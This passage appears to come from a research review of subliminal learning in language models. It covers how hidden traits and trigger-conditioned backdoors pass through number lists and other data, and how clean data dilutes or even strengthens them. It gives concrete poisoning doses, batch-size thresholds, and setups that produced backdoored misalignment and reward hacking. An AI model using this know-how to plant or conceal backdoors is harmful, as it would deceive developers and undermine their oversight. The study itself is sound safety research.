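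Rewording whole answers removes more of the gain from training than the table shows. The original student sometimes lost marks for giving a correct answer in the wrong format. When the researchers counted those answers as correct, its accuracy rose to 46%, while the scores after training hardly changed. By this measure, training on the teacher's answers added 31 percentage points, and training on the answers reworded in one go added only about 7.

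Like dilution by replacement, paraphrasing replaces the teacher's choices with a clean model's. It does so within each answer, so the student can keep the substance of a solution while losing some of the teacher's habits of expression. Paraphrasing adds no clean answers to the set, and calling the result "100% poisoned" or "0% poisoned" would miss the change within each answer.

Paraphrasing can also introduce a trait if the paraphrasing model has it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That (2026)* reports that students acquired an animal preference from faithful paraphrases by a model with that preference. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 when it contradicted the preference. A developer who paraphrases a suspect data set therefore needs a trustworthy model.

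### The jump near 250 examples in GPT-2

Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, report that the hidden trait passes on suddenly, rather than gradually, once the number of teacher examples reaches a threshold. They trained one copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to agree with users' false statements (sycophancy) and another to correct them. The sycophantic copy then wrote lists of random numbers, and the researchers fine-tuned the corrective copy on 100 to 8,000 of those lists.

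The student's rate of sycophancy reached about 94% with 250 lists and stayed within about ten percentage points of that with larger sets. Vir and Bhatnagar interpret this as a sharp transition at a critical amount of poisoned data.

The number is hard to compare with the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues scattered through billions of clean tokens in their pretraining runs. Vir and Bhatnagar mixed in no clean data, so the share was always 100% and only the count varied. Their result could at most show how many lists are enough when a student trains on nothing else. It provides no evidence about dilution by addition or by replacement.

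It is also unclear how sharp the jump is. The next set below 250 lists had 100, so a steady climb between those sizes would have produced the same results.

Their measure of sycophancy is a bigger problem. They scored replies with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A reply that endorses a false claim and one that corrects it can share a subject and most of their words, so similarity doesn't reliably distinguish them. The method also scores replies that make no sense, which a small model may produce after training on number lists. Scores for reasoning fell by about 25% in all the students, including those trained on lists from the original GPT-2. The training evidently did general damage, and some of the apparent sycophancy could be a result of that damage.

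A later study could test the threshold by trying more sizes between 100 and 250 and having people or a capable language model judge the replies.

### Hidden signals behind a trigger

The dose results so far concern unconditional traits. When a hidden signal teaches a backdoor, the evidence for a minimum count is stronger.

Clarke and colleagues describe an experiment that Keshavs published on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. Keshavs gave Qwen3.5-9B a political bias using training sets of 20,000 examples each, of which 0.5% to 20% were poisoned. The trigger was at the start of the model's reply instead of in the prompt. The effect did not grow linearly with the poisoned share.

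Because the total was fixed, the number of poisoned examples rose in proportion to their share, from 100 to 4,000, and the effect was not linear in that number either. This could mean that the effect levels off at high doses or that it appears only above a minimum dose. Keshavs did not vary the amount of clean data while keeping the poisoned examples fixed, so the experiment can't show whether adding clean data would have reduced the effect.

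Clarke and colleagues varied the number of teacher examples while keeping the clean data fixed. Their teacher was instructed to answer in German and wrote number lists in reply to prompts that contained a trigger. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 of these lists, mixed with 100,000 clean ones, before it began to answer in German after the trigger. In this design the share rises with the count, so the result alone doesn't show which one matters. But they also found that the same share could produce a high rate of German replies in a large dataset and none in a small one, which a minimum count can explain but a required share can't.

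Runs without any clean data also suggest that a minimum number of examples is needed. A small version of Gemma 3 learned the backdoor once it was trained on about 50,000 poisoned lists. As in Prasanna and colleagues' repetition experiment, the student needed a large number of examples even though the share was 100% throughout.

In some of these experiments, adding clean lists strengthened the backdoor, so neither a fixed share nor a fixed count describes the whole pattern. But at very low shares, adding more clean data weakened it. The decline began when the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example, which is a share of about 0.8% with 128 examples per batch.

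## What does clean data do to a hidden trait during training?

Clean data weakens a hidden trait to the extent that the trait would make the student model worse at predicting that data. Clean number lists should therefore dilute a trait learned from number lists, but other text should dilute it little if the trait barely changes the student's predictions on that text. This follows from a linear model of training, which is based on evidence that the student copies a single direction in its teacher's internal activity.

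### A trait as one direction in the activations

A language model turns a prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can change the model's behaviour. For each teacher, Blank and colleagues computed a vector by taking the average difference between its activations under an instruction such as "You love cats" and under a neutral one. They computed each student's vector from its activations before and after fine-tuning. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the shift in the student's activations aligned more and more closely with the teacher's vector. For students trained on clean lists, the cosine similarity between the shift and the teacher's vector stayed at about 0.1.

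They then inserted and removed these vectors to test whether they cause the transfer.

| Where | Inserting the vector | Removing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, while it writes number lists | Without any instruction, the lists still pass on the preference | With the instruction in place, the lists pass on almost nothing |
| Student, while it answers questions | An untrained model names the animal much more often | A trained student loses more than half of the preference |

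The vectors also predicted which traits would transfer. In tests of 16 animals on a Qwen model, students tended to pick up a preference for the animals whose vectors most changed the untrained model's answers (a correlation of 0.75). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the vector had no effect on the answers, and the preference did not transfer. Students even copied random vectors, although these gave them no recognisable trait.

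The account is incomplete. In Qwen, adding the student's vector to an untrained model did not reproduce the whole preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also reports a conflicting result from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. When a steering vector had given the teacher its trait, the student copied that vector at the layer where the researchers had inserted it, but when the trait came from an instruction, the student acquired the preference without copying the vector.

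Part of the disagreement may come from how the two groups computed the vector. Blank and colleagues derived it from the instruction itself, while the other group used prompts such as "Tell me about cats". But the second group also trained a steering vector directly on the lists from instructed teachers, and that vector did not reliably produce the preference. An instruction changes the activations at every layer, so one vector at one layer may not reproduce its effect closely enough. The single-direction account is therefore best supported for steered teachers and only approximate for instructed ones.

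### Why sampled number lists teach a trait slowly

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, studied a trait designed to be a single direction. Their teacher was a model with a known vector v added in most layers. Their student was the same model with all its weights frozen and one trainable vector x, which started at zero. They trained the student on the teacher's number lists and measured how closely the direction of x matched that of v.

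The student was trained in two ways. In the usual way, it saw only the numbers the teacher happened to write. In the other, it saw the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token. With full probabilities, the student recovered v almost exactly from a few hundred lists. With sampled numbers, it recovered v much less accurately, even after tens of thousands of lists. A few hundred lists therefore contain enough information about the trait, but random sampling makes it hard to recover.

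Yet the first training step was nearly the same in both cases, and in both it pointed in a poor direction. Chen and colleagues explain this with the Fisher matrix F, which describes how strongly a shift in each direction changes the model's output probabilities on number lists. For a small shift d, the change (measured as KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions) is about ½dᵀFd. Near the starting point, each training step pushes the student by an amount proportional to

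F(v − x) − ξ,

where ξ is the sampling noise. This noise averages zero and has covariance F/N, where N is the number of training tokens. Full probabilities remove it.

At the start x is zero, so the push is Fv instead of v. Components of the trait that strongly affect the numbers dominate the push, and those that hardly affect them almost disappear. Partly reversing this distortion with an estimate of F made the first step point much closer to v for all five animals tested. The strength of the correction was chosen using knowledge of v, so this was a test of the explanation and not a usable method.

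Training gradually makes the same correction. Along a direction where F has curvature λ, the student has acquired a fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ

of the trait after k steps of size η, leaving noise aside. If ηλ is 0.1, it reaches 90% in 22 steps. If ηλ is 0.001, that takes about 2,300. In a run with full probabilities and only 500 lists, the student recovered 99% of the trait in the steepest group of directions after 10,000 steps and 77% in the flattest.

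The correction also amplifies the noise. At the end of training, the noise along a direction with curvature λ has variance 1/(Nλ), so its standard deviation is ten times larger in a direction with a hundredth of the curvature. Training for longer recovers more of the trait at first, but eventually adds more noise than signal. With 500 lists of sampled numbers, the error was lowest after 100 steps. By step 1,000 it was 2.8 times the error of a student that had learned nothing. The best stopping point came later each time the number of lists doubled, moving from 100 steps with 500 lists to 190, 330, 560 and finally 880 steps with 8,000 lists.

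Repeating a small data set also repeats its sampling errors, which is consistent with the weak transfer from repeated answers in Prasanna and colleagues' experiment. New answers to old prompts help. Chen and colleagues found that repeatedly sampling from 500 prompts worked as well as adding new prompts. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a post on the forum LessWrong, students with large adapters trained for 40 passes on 10,000 lists but never caught up with students that trained for two passes on 25,800 lists, even though the first group processed nearly eight times as many examples.

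*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found a similar advantage for full probabilities in small Pythia models. The student wrote the texts and the teacher supplied the probabilities. A few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts.

Chen and colleagues assume in their model that shifts are small and that F stays roughly constant during training. They have not tested the model on instructed teachers or on students whose other weights can change.

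### Clean lists from the unaffected model

Chen and colleagues did not train on mixtures. The following calculations extend their linear model and are not results from their paper.

Suppose a share w of the training tokens comes from the teacher and the rest from the unaffected model, in answer to the same prompts. The teacher's lists pull x towards v, and the clean lists pull it back towards zero, where the student still matches the unaffected model. Leaving noise aside, the average push is

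wF(v − x) + (1−w)F(0 − x) = F(wv − x).

Training converges at x = wv, where x is the student's learned trait, w is the fraction of teacher data, and v is the trait vector. A student trained to convergence on a mixture with 10% teacher data therefore acquires one tenth of the trait vector, however much data the mixture contains.

Adding clean data shrinks the trait faster than it shrinks the noise. With m teacher tokens among N in total, the trait is proportional to the teacher's share, m/N, while the noise along a direction of curvature λ has standard deviation 1/√(Nλ). The signal-to-noise ratio along that direction is therefore proportional to m/√N. If the teacher count stays fixed and clean lists quadruple the size of the data set, the trait falls to a quarter and its ratio to the noise falls to a half. The same rule described how far bad points shifted the median relative to its sampling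 error.

Behaviour need not shrink in proportion to the vector. Suppose the full vector raises the chance that a student names the owl from 1% to 60%, and the log-odds of naming it rise linearly with the size of the vector. Three quarters of the vector then gives 30%, half gives 11% and a tenth gives 1.6%. Replacing a quarter of the data with clean data would therefore remove a quarter of the vector but halve the rate at which the student names the owl. That drop is still smaller than the near-total loss that Clarke and colleagues cite from Schrodi and colleagues' experiment. The linear model correctly predicts that clean data weakens the trait in that experiment, but it underestimates by how much.

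### Number frequencies and a test within each list

Tang and colleagues tested dilution within individual lists while studying how much of the trait depends on number frequencies alone. They recorded how often each number came first in lists from a given teacher, such as one that loved dogs. They then took lists from the unaffected model and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order of the numbers.

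In three versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters, these artificial lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer, depending on the version and the animal. In four OLMo models with about a billion parameters, they preserved only 5% to 36%. The earlier finding that shuffling destroys the effect therefore doesn't hold for every model. The teachers in the main Pythia comparisons wrote only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per list on average, so shuffling could change little about the order within their lists.

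Transfer depended on which numbers were common. When the researchers reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same digit count, transfer fell to near the control level in five of six comparisons.

The dilution test compared lists containing a single number drawn from the teacher's frequencies with lists where one such number was followed by about nine clean numbers from the unaffected model. The diluted lists transferred less of the trait in all six comparisons. Lists with three teacher-like numbers and about seven clean ones also transferred less than a single teacher-like number alone, so tripling the count of teacher-like numbers did not make up for the drop in their share from 100% to about 30%.

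Tang and colleagues conclude that the clean numbers actively dilute the signal, but they may only have reduced the weight of the teacher-like number in each update. If training averages the error over all the numbers in a batch, as is usual, adding nine others after that number cuts its influence to about a tenth. Adding whole clean lists would be different because it would also increase the number of updates.

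### Text of another kind

The result x = wv depends on the clean text having the same Fisher matrix as the teacher's lists. Newspaper articles or computer code would have a different one. Consider a single direction, that of the trait, and let t be the curvature there for the carrier and h the curvature for the added text. The teacher's examples pull with strength wt(v − x), and the added text pulls back with strength (1−w)hx. They balance when the student retains a fraction

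wt / (wt + (1−w)h)

of the trait. The table gives this fraction for several kinds of added text.

| Teacher's share | h = 10t | h = t | h = t/10 | h = t/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 10% | 53% | 92% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

When 10% of the training tokens come from the teacher, the student keeps 10% of the trait if the clean text is as sensitive to the trait as the carrier is, and 92% if the clean text is one hundredth as sensitive. In the second case, halving the trait takes 100 clean tokens for every teacher token.

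This is the formula for the local share, with h/t in place of the rate at which clean examples contain a trigger. Clean text matters for a backdoor if it contains the trigger, and for a hidden trait if the trait would change the model's predictions about that text. The text doesn't have to be about the trait's subject. For example, clean number lists can dilute a preference for owls.

Unrelated text may therefore dilute a hidden trait very little. But text that looks unrelated to number lists may still be sensitive to the trait. A love of owls might change a model's predictions on a nature article more than its predictions on numbers, which would make h larger than t. Tang and colleagues give some reason to expect this, using teachers that had learned to love bears from ordinary prose. On continuations of web text and similar documents, bear-related words appeared among these teachers' ten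 most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as in the original model.

A researcher who knows the trait vector could estimate h/t directly by adding the vector to the model and comparing the average change in output probabilities on newspaper text with the change on number lists. This works because, for a small vector, the average change is proportional to the curvature. A developer who doesn't know the trait can't run this test.

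The formula also assumes that the added text does not favour the trait. Articles full of praise for owls would pull x towards v instead of towards zero. Even neutral text can have a pull of its own if the student still has something to learn from it. In this one-direction model, neutral clean data can only weaken a trait, so the cases where it strengthened one need another explanation, such as the ridge-regression model in the next section.

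### Training that stops early

Both formulas describe a student trained to convergence. Earlier in training, the student has picked up less of the trait, so clean examples reduce it less, and the number of teacher examples matters more.

In this example, the student trains for one pass, in batches of 32, on the 5,000 teacher examples from the first section mixed with clean examples from the unaffected model. After k steps, the student has acquired a fraction w[1 − (1−ηλ)ᵏ] of the trait along a direction with curvature λ. The table shows this fraction for directions that the student learns at different speeds.

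| Training set | Steps | Fast (ηλ = 0.1) | Slower (ηλ = 0.001) | Slowest (ηλ = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 teacher examples | 157 | 100% | 15% | 1.6% |
| With 45,000 clean ones | 1,563 | 10% | 7.9% | 1.4% |
| With 495,000 clean ones | 15,625 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In the fast column, the share of teacher examples determines the result. In the slowest column, a hundredfold dilution only halves the trait, because each teacher example moves the student slightly and the clean examples hardly reverse it. The same student can thus respond to the share of teacher examples in one direction and to their count in another. In the slowest column, though, the student never acquires more than 2% of the trait, so the effect would matter mainly for a trait so strong that a small fraction of it is noticeable.

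### Does the optimiser matter?

The linear model uses plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Blank and colleagues found that students trained by plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) fitted the number lists about as well but did not acquire the preference. A few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates and outweighed the weak push towards the trait. They concluded that subliminal learning in language models needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam.

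Other experiments contradict that as a general rule. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that SGD and a variant of Adam produced similar transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Blank and colleagues used. When Tang and colleagues trained a small adapter in Pythia, SGD produced at least as much transfer as the Adam variant, but only at a learning rate several hundred times higher. When they trained all the weights, SGD transferred the trait, while the Adam variant did not at any of eight learning rates. The students that acquired the trait also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Feng and colleagues found that SGD produces transfer with enough data.

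Blank and colleagues could not reproduce another group's success with SGD, so the outcome evidently depends on tuning. In the linear model, the optimiser changes how quickly the student approaches the balance between teacher and clean data, but not the balance itself. The choice of optimiser therefore matters most when training stops early, because speeding up a slow direction makes the result depend more on the share and less on the count.

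### When students acquire the trait

The push F(v − x) is largest at the start, when the student has none of the trait, so the linear model predicts rapid early learning along steep directions. In Kitkana and Arora's digit classifier, the training steps aligned best with the teacher's skill early on, when the skill also improved fastest. *Liminal Training*, a workshop abstract about two small Qwen models, reports that students acquired the trait abruptly within the first 10 to 20 steps.

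In a longer study of the same method, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found a less regular pattern. They tracked the probability of the teacher's animal throughout training in five models. It often spiked and then fell, and for some animals it moved in the wrong direction. Amplified sampling noise could cause this rise and fall, as it did in Chen and colleagues' runs with few lists, but there could be other causes.

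A trait can also seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers measure it. In one run in the LessWrong post, the student's sampled answers almost never named the cat for a thousand steps, then abruptly began to. The probability of that answer had been rising smoothly from the start, but the sampling method discarded unlikely words, so the preference didn't show until the probability crossed a cutoff. A test of diluted data that counts only sampled answers could miss a weakened trait for the same reason.

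Yanagisawa and colleagues limited transfer by penalising the student early in training for moving away from the original model's output probabilities on the teacher's examples. The penalty stayed at full strength for the first of three passes through the data and then faded to zero. This is close to mixing in clean answers from the unaffected model, except that the student trains on full probabilities. With number lists, the animal's probability rose by 0.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.0 without the penalty. With worked solutions to maths problems, it rose by 0.85 points instead of 3.3, while maths accuracy rose by 22 points instead of 23.

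Under the linear model, a temporary penalty should not give lasting protection. Once the penalty is removed, only the teacher's examples influence the student, so the trait should return in full with enough further training. Either these students stopped training well before convergence, or early training has effects that a linear model leaves out.

The researchers also report that a penalty early in training gave a better trade-off than one applied late. However, they averaged the trait over the whole of training, and a late penalty cannot lower the values recorded before it began. The comparison therefore favours early penalties and provides little evidence about the finished model.

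Holding a student close to its starting point can strengthen a trait instead of suppressing it. This happened when Feng and colleagues penalised large changes to the weights. Without a penalty, students with a large adapter barely acquired a preference for cats from 10,000 number lists. With a suitable penalty, they acquired it about as strongly as students with a much smaller adapter, or more so. A penalty on weights limits changes in every direction, including the many that only fit noise, and may leave the trait as one of the simplest ways to fit the lists. Yanagisawa and colleagues' penalty instead acts directly on the outputs that the trait changes. However, Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger pull towards the original model's outputs increased transfer when students learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

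## When does adding clean data strengthen a hidden trait?

Clean data strengthened a hidden trait in experiments where every poisoned example contained a trigger and the clean examples had the same task and format but no trigger. The poisoned examples taught a student almost nothing on their own but produced a backdoor when mixed with the clean ones. Clarke and colleagues call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. The one-direction model in the previous section can't produce this effect.

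### Number lists from a German-speaking teacher

In the main experiment, the teacher was Qwen3-8B instructed to answer only in German. It wrote number lists for prompts in which the user gave a certain first name, the trigger. The original Qwen3-8B wrote the clean lists for prompts with other names or no name. A format check removed everything except lists of whole numbers, so the training data contained no German.

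The student started as the original Qwen3-8B and trained on the lists for ten passes. Clarke and colleagues then gave it ten everyday prompts, such as a request for a short story. They tested each prompt with the trigger name, with no name, and with four other names, two of which had never appeared in the training data.

The student never answered in German after training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone. After training on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, which lowered the poisoned share to 4.8%, it answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger name and never when it didn't.

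The effect also appeared with another model and another trait. Adding clean lists to 15,000 poisoned ones took the smaller Gemma-3-4b-it from 0% to 98.7% German. When the teacher loved owls, 10,000 poisoned lists alone raised the student's preference for owls by only 0.4 percentage points more after the trigger name than after other names. Adding 100,000 clean lists increased that difference to 49.8 points.

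Adding data also lengthens training, so the extra steps might have caused the change. To check, Clarke and colleagues trained students on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took. These students still never answered in German. Others trained on 100,000 poisoned lists for a similar number of steps, and at most 4% of their answers were in German. German answers were about as common after unfamiliar names as after the trigger name. The researchers did not repeat this control for the smaller mixtures, so extra steps may still have affected those results.

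Repetition doesn't explain the result either. Students that made one pass through 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists answered in German 84% of the time. Two groups that made ten passes through a tenth as much data reached 72% and 77%.

### The peak at intermediate shares

Clarke and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned lists while keeping the training set at 30,000 lists, so every student trained for the same number of steps. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poisoned lists, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% again when all were poisoned. Replacing 21,000 of the 30,000 poisoned lists with clean ones therefore strengthened the backdoor, even though it reduced both the number and the share of poisoned lists.

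The exact position of the peak is uncertain. In a second set of runs with newly generated lists, the rate was 36.7% at a 30% share and reached its maximum of 46% at a 35% share. Teachers instructed to answer in Spanish or French gave curves of the same shape, with peaks of about 30%.

The German responses required the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every prompt in nine versions of the experiment, some of which had produced German more than 90% of the time, the rate fell to 0% in all nine. These results give no reason to expect clean lists to strengthen an unconditional trait, such as the original owl preference.

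### Bird names, reward hacking and handwritten digits

Three further experiments produced the effect without subliminal learning. The table gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour in each.

| Experiment | Poisoned examples alone, with trigger | Mixture, with trigger | Mixture, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| German after number lists | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| 19th-century persona after bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% | at most 6.1% |
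| Misalignment after reward hacking | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | at most 0.3% |

The bird experiment used names from Audubon's *Birds of America*, published in 1838. In the 600 poisoned examples, the response to a request for a bird species was a name that has since gone out of use. The 20,000 clean examples used names from the same book that are still in use. The resulting student answered general questions, such as those about immigration or new inventions, as if it were living in the 19th century, but only after the trigger name.

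The language model that scored these answers was lenient. A person read 220 Gemma answers that it had counted and found a coherent persona in 55.5% of them. On a smaller sample, the same reader accepted 47.5% and a stricter reader accepted 27.5%, so the true rates may be half as high or less. Many of the rejected answers still contained old-fashioned fragments, which also appeared only after the trigger name, so the contrast between prompts is real.

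The reward-hacking experiment involved inoculation prompting, a safety technique that Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced to stop a model from learning bad behaviour in its training data. The developer adds an explicit request for the behaviour to the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and doesn't adopt it in general.

In Clarke and colleagues' version, the poisoned examples were answers that gamed a stated grading rule under an inoculation instruction. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt. When tested under the inoculation instruction, a student trained on 970 poisoned examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 194 of the 970 examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate was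 15.7%. Under a similar instruction that did not mention gaming anything, the rate was 9.5%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

The effect of clean data is clearest in the digit classifier. Its 500 poisoned images were digits from 0 to 4 with a small white patch in one corner and the label 7. Every training set also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training on these 2,500 images, the network labelled most digits from 0 to 4 as 7, including 83.5% of those without the patch. It had evidently learned to label digits from 0 to 4 as 7, and the patch had little effect on other digits.

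Clarke and colleagues then added 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch. These digits contradicted the first rule but were consistent with a rule that the patch means 7. The network now misread 60.5% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, although no training image showed any of those digits with the patch. All runs had 1,500 training steps, so the network trained on each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38.

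### Which clean data strengthens a trait

In several experiments, Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean examples with other kinds of data. The table gives the rate of the unwanted behaviour in Qwen3-8B with the trigger present. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions, and GSM8K contains maths word problems.

| Experiment | Clean examples | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | None | 6.7% |
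| | Similar tasks | 15.7% |
| | Alpaca | 9.7% |
| | Coding instructions | 8.8% |
| | Science and logic questions | 7.6% |
| | GSM8K | 6.0% |
| German, 10,000 poisoned and 20,000 clean | Number lists | 33.6% |
| | Half number lists, half Alpaca | 28.4% or 10.4% |
| | Alpaca | 0% |
| Bird names | Modern names of the same birds | 60.1% |
| | Other modern bird names | 41.0% |
| | Old names still in use | 39.8% |
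| | Dolly | at most 0.5% |

The more the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones, the stronger the backdoor became. Modern names for the same birds had the largest effect, and they differ from the poisoned answers only in being modern. General instructions had no effect in the German and bird experiments. Alpaca may have had a small effect in the reward-hacking experiment, where the poisoned tasks were also short instructions to write a poem or a function, but the increase was only three percentage points.

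Unrelated data didn't reliably protect the student either. When Alpaca examples replaced half the clean number lists, the rate was 28.4% with answers from the original model and 10.4% with the answers supplied in the dataset, and the backdoor still worked in both cases. Both students had the same 10,000 poisoned and 10,000 clean lists, so the difference in rates came from the source of the Alpaca answers.

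Gemma learned the backdoor even when random numbers in the right format replaced the clean answers, but its highest rates were 38% to 46%, down from 88% to 98% with the clean answers. Random numbers had no consistent effect on Qwen.

The clean data that most strengthens a hidden trait can come from the poisoned teacher itself. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained a teacher that was misaligned only when the trigger name was present, then had it write number lists for prompts with and without the name. When students trained on both kinds of list, their rate of misaligned answers with the name present peaked at 74.6%, compared with 33.6% when the original model wrote the clean lists. A developer who took all the data from such a teacher would get both the poisoned examples and the best-matched clean ones.

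Clean examples that contain the trigger should weaken the backdoor, because they show normal behaviour in its presence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that when researchers mistakenly gave harmless examples the inoculation instruction, the unwanted behaviour could become less common under that instruction, because the added examples weakened the association between the instruction and the behaviour. We would expect this dilution from the local share, since the added examples lower the share of poisoned examples among those with the trigger.

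### Too few poisoned examples per batch

Even well-matched clean data had no effect below a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned lists produced no German answers, while 500 produced them 18% of the time, 1,500 produced them 70% of the time and 5,000 produced them 72% of the time. The minimum was higher for Gemma, at a few thousand poisoned lists in a set of 30,000.

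These figures depend on the batch size, which was 128. Clarke and colleagues repeated the run with 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists at five batch sizes.

| Batch size | Average number of poisoned lists per batch | Highest rate of German (three runs per size) |
|---|---|---|
| 16, 32 and 64 | 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32 | 0% in all nine runs |
| 128 | 0.64 | 30% in one run, 0% in two |
| 256 | 1.27 | 24% in two runs, 2% in one |

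Every row has the same number and share of poisoned lists, so neither can explain the difference. The small-batch runs also had more training steps. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the student needs about one poisoned list per batch.

Too much clean data can therefore weaken the backdoor again. With 500 poisoned lists and a batch size of 128, two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24%, but two runs with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%. But with 1,500 poisoned lists, the peak stayed between 42% and 62% even with 400,000 clean lists, when the average batch contained only 0.48 poisoned ones. The failures at small batch sizes may also be due to noise, because a small batch gives a less accurate estimate of the average gradient.

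Neither one poisoned example per batch nor a minimum of 500 is a general rule. Souly and colleagues' poisoned examples showed the behaviour openly, and their backdoors formed at a batch size of one. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student based on Qwen3.5-9B learned to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name. When it trained on text sampled from the teacher, it first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Students that trained on the teacher's probabilities for every next token learned the behaviour from a set of 90,000 examples. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that random sampling makes a hidden signal hard to recover.

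### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a linear relation while penalising large coefficients. In every poisoned example, either the task (such as a request for numbers and a reply in list form) or the trigger could account for the trait. Because the two always occur together, poisoned examples alone can't show which one is responsible. Clean examples have the task without the trigger or the trait, which rules out the task as the cause.

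The regression has five quantities:

- n_p is the number of poisoned examples.
- n_c is the number of clean examples.
- q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger.
- a is the penalty for attributing the trait to the task, expressed as a number of examples.
- c is the penalty for attributing the trait to the trigger, in the same units.

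The penalties keep the student close to the original model. Clarke and colleagues assume that *a* is much smaller than *c*. A network represents the type of task far more strongly than a single name, so a small change in the weight on the task is enough to produce the trait.

The formula follows in two steps. Let the full trait have size 1. The student attributes a part t to the task and a part g to the trigger, and leaves a part r unexplained, so r + t + g = 1. Ridge regression chooses the split that minimises

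n_p·r² + (a + q·n_c)·t² + c·g².

The first term is the error on poisoned examples. The second combines the error on clean examples with the penalty on the task, and the third is the penalty on the trigger. At the minimum, shifting a little of the trait from one part to another can't reduce the total, so

n_p·r = (a + q·n_c)·t = c·g.

Writing r and t in terms of g and substituting them into r + t + g = 1 gives the fraction of the trait attributed to the trigger, which Clarke and colleagues call L:

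L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

They assume that ordinary chat prompts don't contain the training task, so on these prompts the student shows a fraction L of the trait if the trigger is present and none otherwise.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. The student ties 96% of the trait to the task, so the trait doesn't appear in conversation. With 100,000 clean examples and q = 1, L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. Tying the trait to the task would now cause errors on 100,000 clean examples, so only 1% of the trait remains tied to it.

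The table gives L for 5,000 poisoned examples and clean data of different kinds.

| Clean examples | q = 1 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Unrelated clean data has no effect in any amount. Loosely related data has the same effect as a smaller amount of closely matched data. However much clean data a developer adds, L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p), where n_p is the number of poisoned examples. This limit is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.25 for 500, so the trait may be too weak to notice if there are too few poisoned examples.

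The formula also produces a peak when the total number of examples is fixed, because an entirely poisoned set has nothing to rule out the task and an entirely clean set has no trait to learn. With q = 1, the peak should come when half the examples are poisoned, but in the experiments it came at 30% or 35%. This is weak evidence against the formula, since its curve is nearly flat between 30% and 50%. For 30,000 examples and the same constants, L is 0.81 at a 30% share and 0.83 at 50%.

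Measurements inside two students support this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had shifted each student's activations in the direction produced by an instruction to speak German. That instruction shifts the original model's activations by 736 units. In a student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 units on prompts with the trigger name and 51 on other prompts. In a student trained on 5,000 of those lists plus 100,000 clean ones, the shift was 600 units on prompts with the trigger name. On other prompts, that student's activations moved almost at right angles to the German direction.

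### What the regression does not explain

Gemma answered in German 10% to 30% of the time after training on 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and 100% of the time after 200,000. These results contradict the formula, which limits the share of the trait that poisoned examples alone can transmit to a/(a + c), or 0.03 with the constants above. Clean data was needed only over a middle range, from a few thousand to about 50,000 poisoned lists for Gemma and from about 500 to more than 100,000 for Qwen.

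More examples of both kinds should always raise L. But in the experiment with the misaligned teacher, training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists led to misaligned answers 70% of the time, while training on 150,000 of each led to them only 26% of the time. With the constants above and q = 1, the formula gives 0.75 for the smaller set and 0.98 for the larger.

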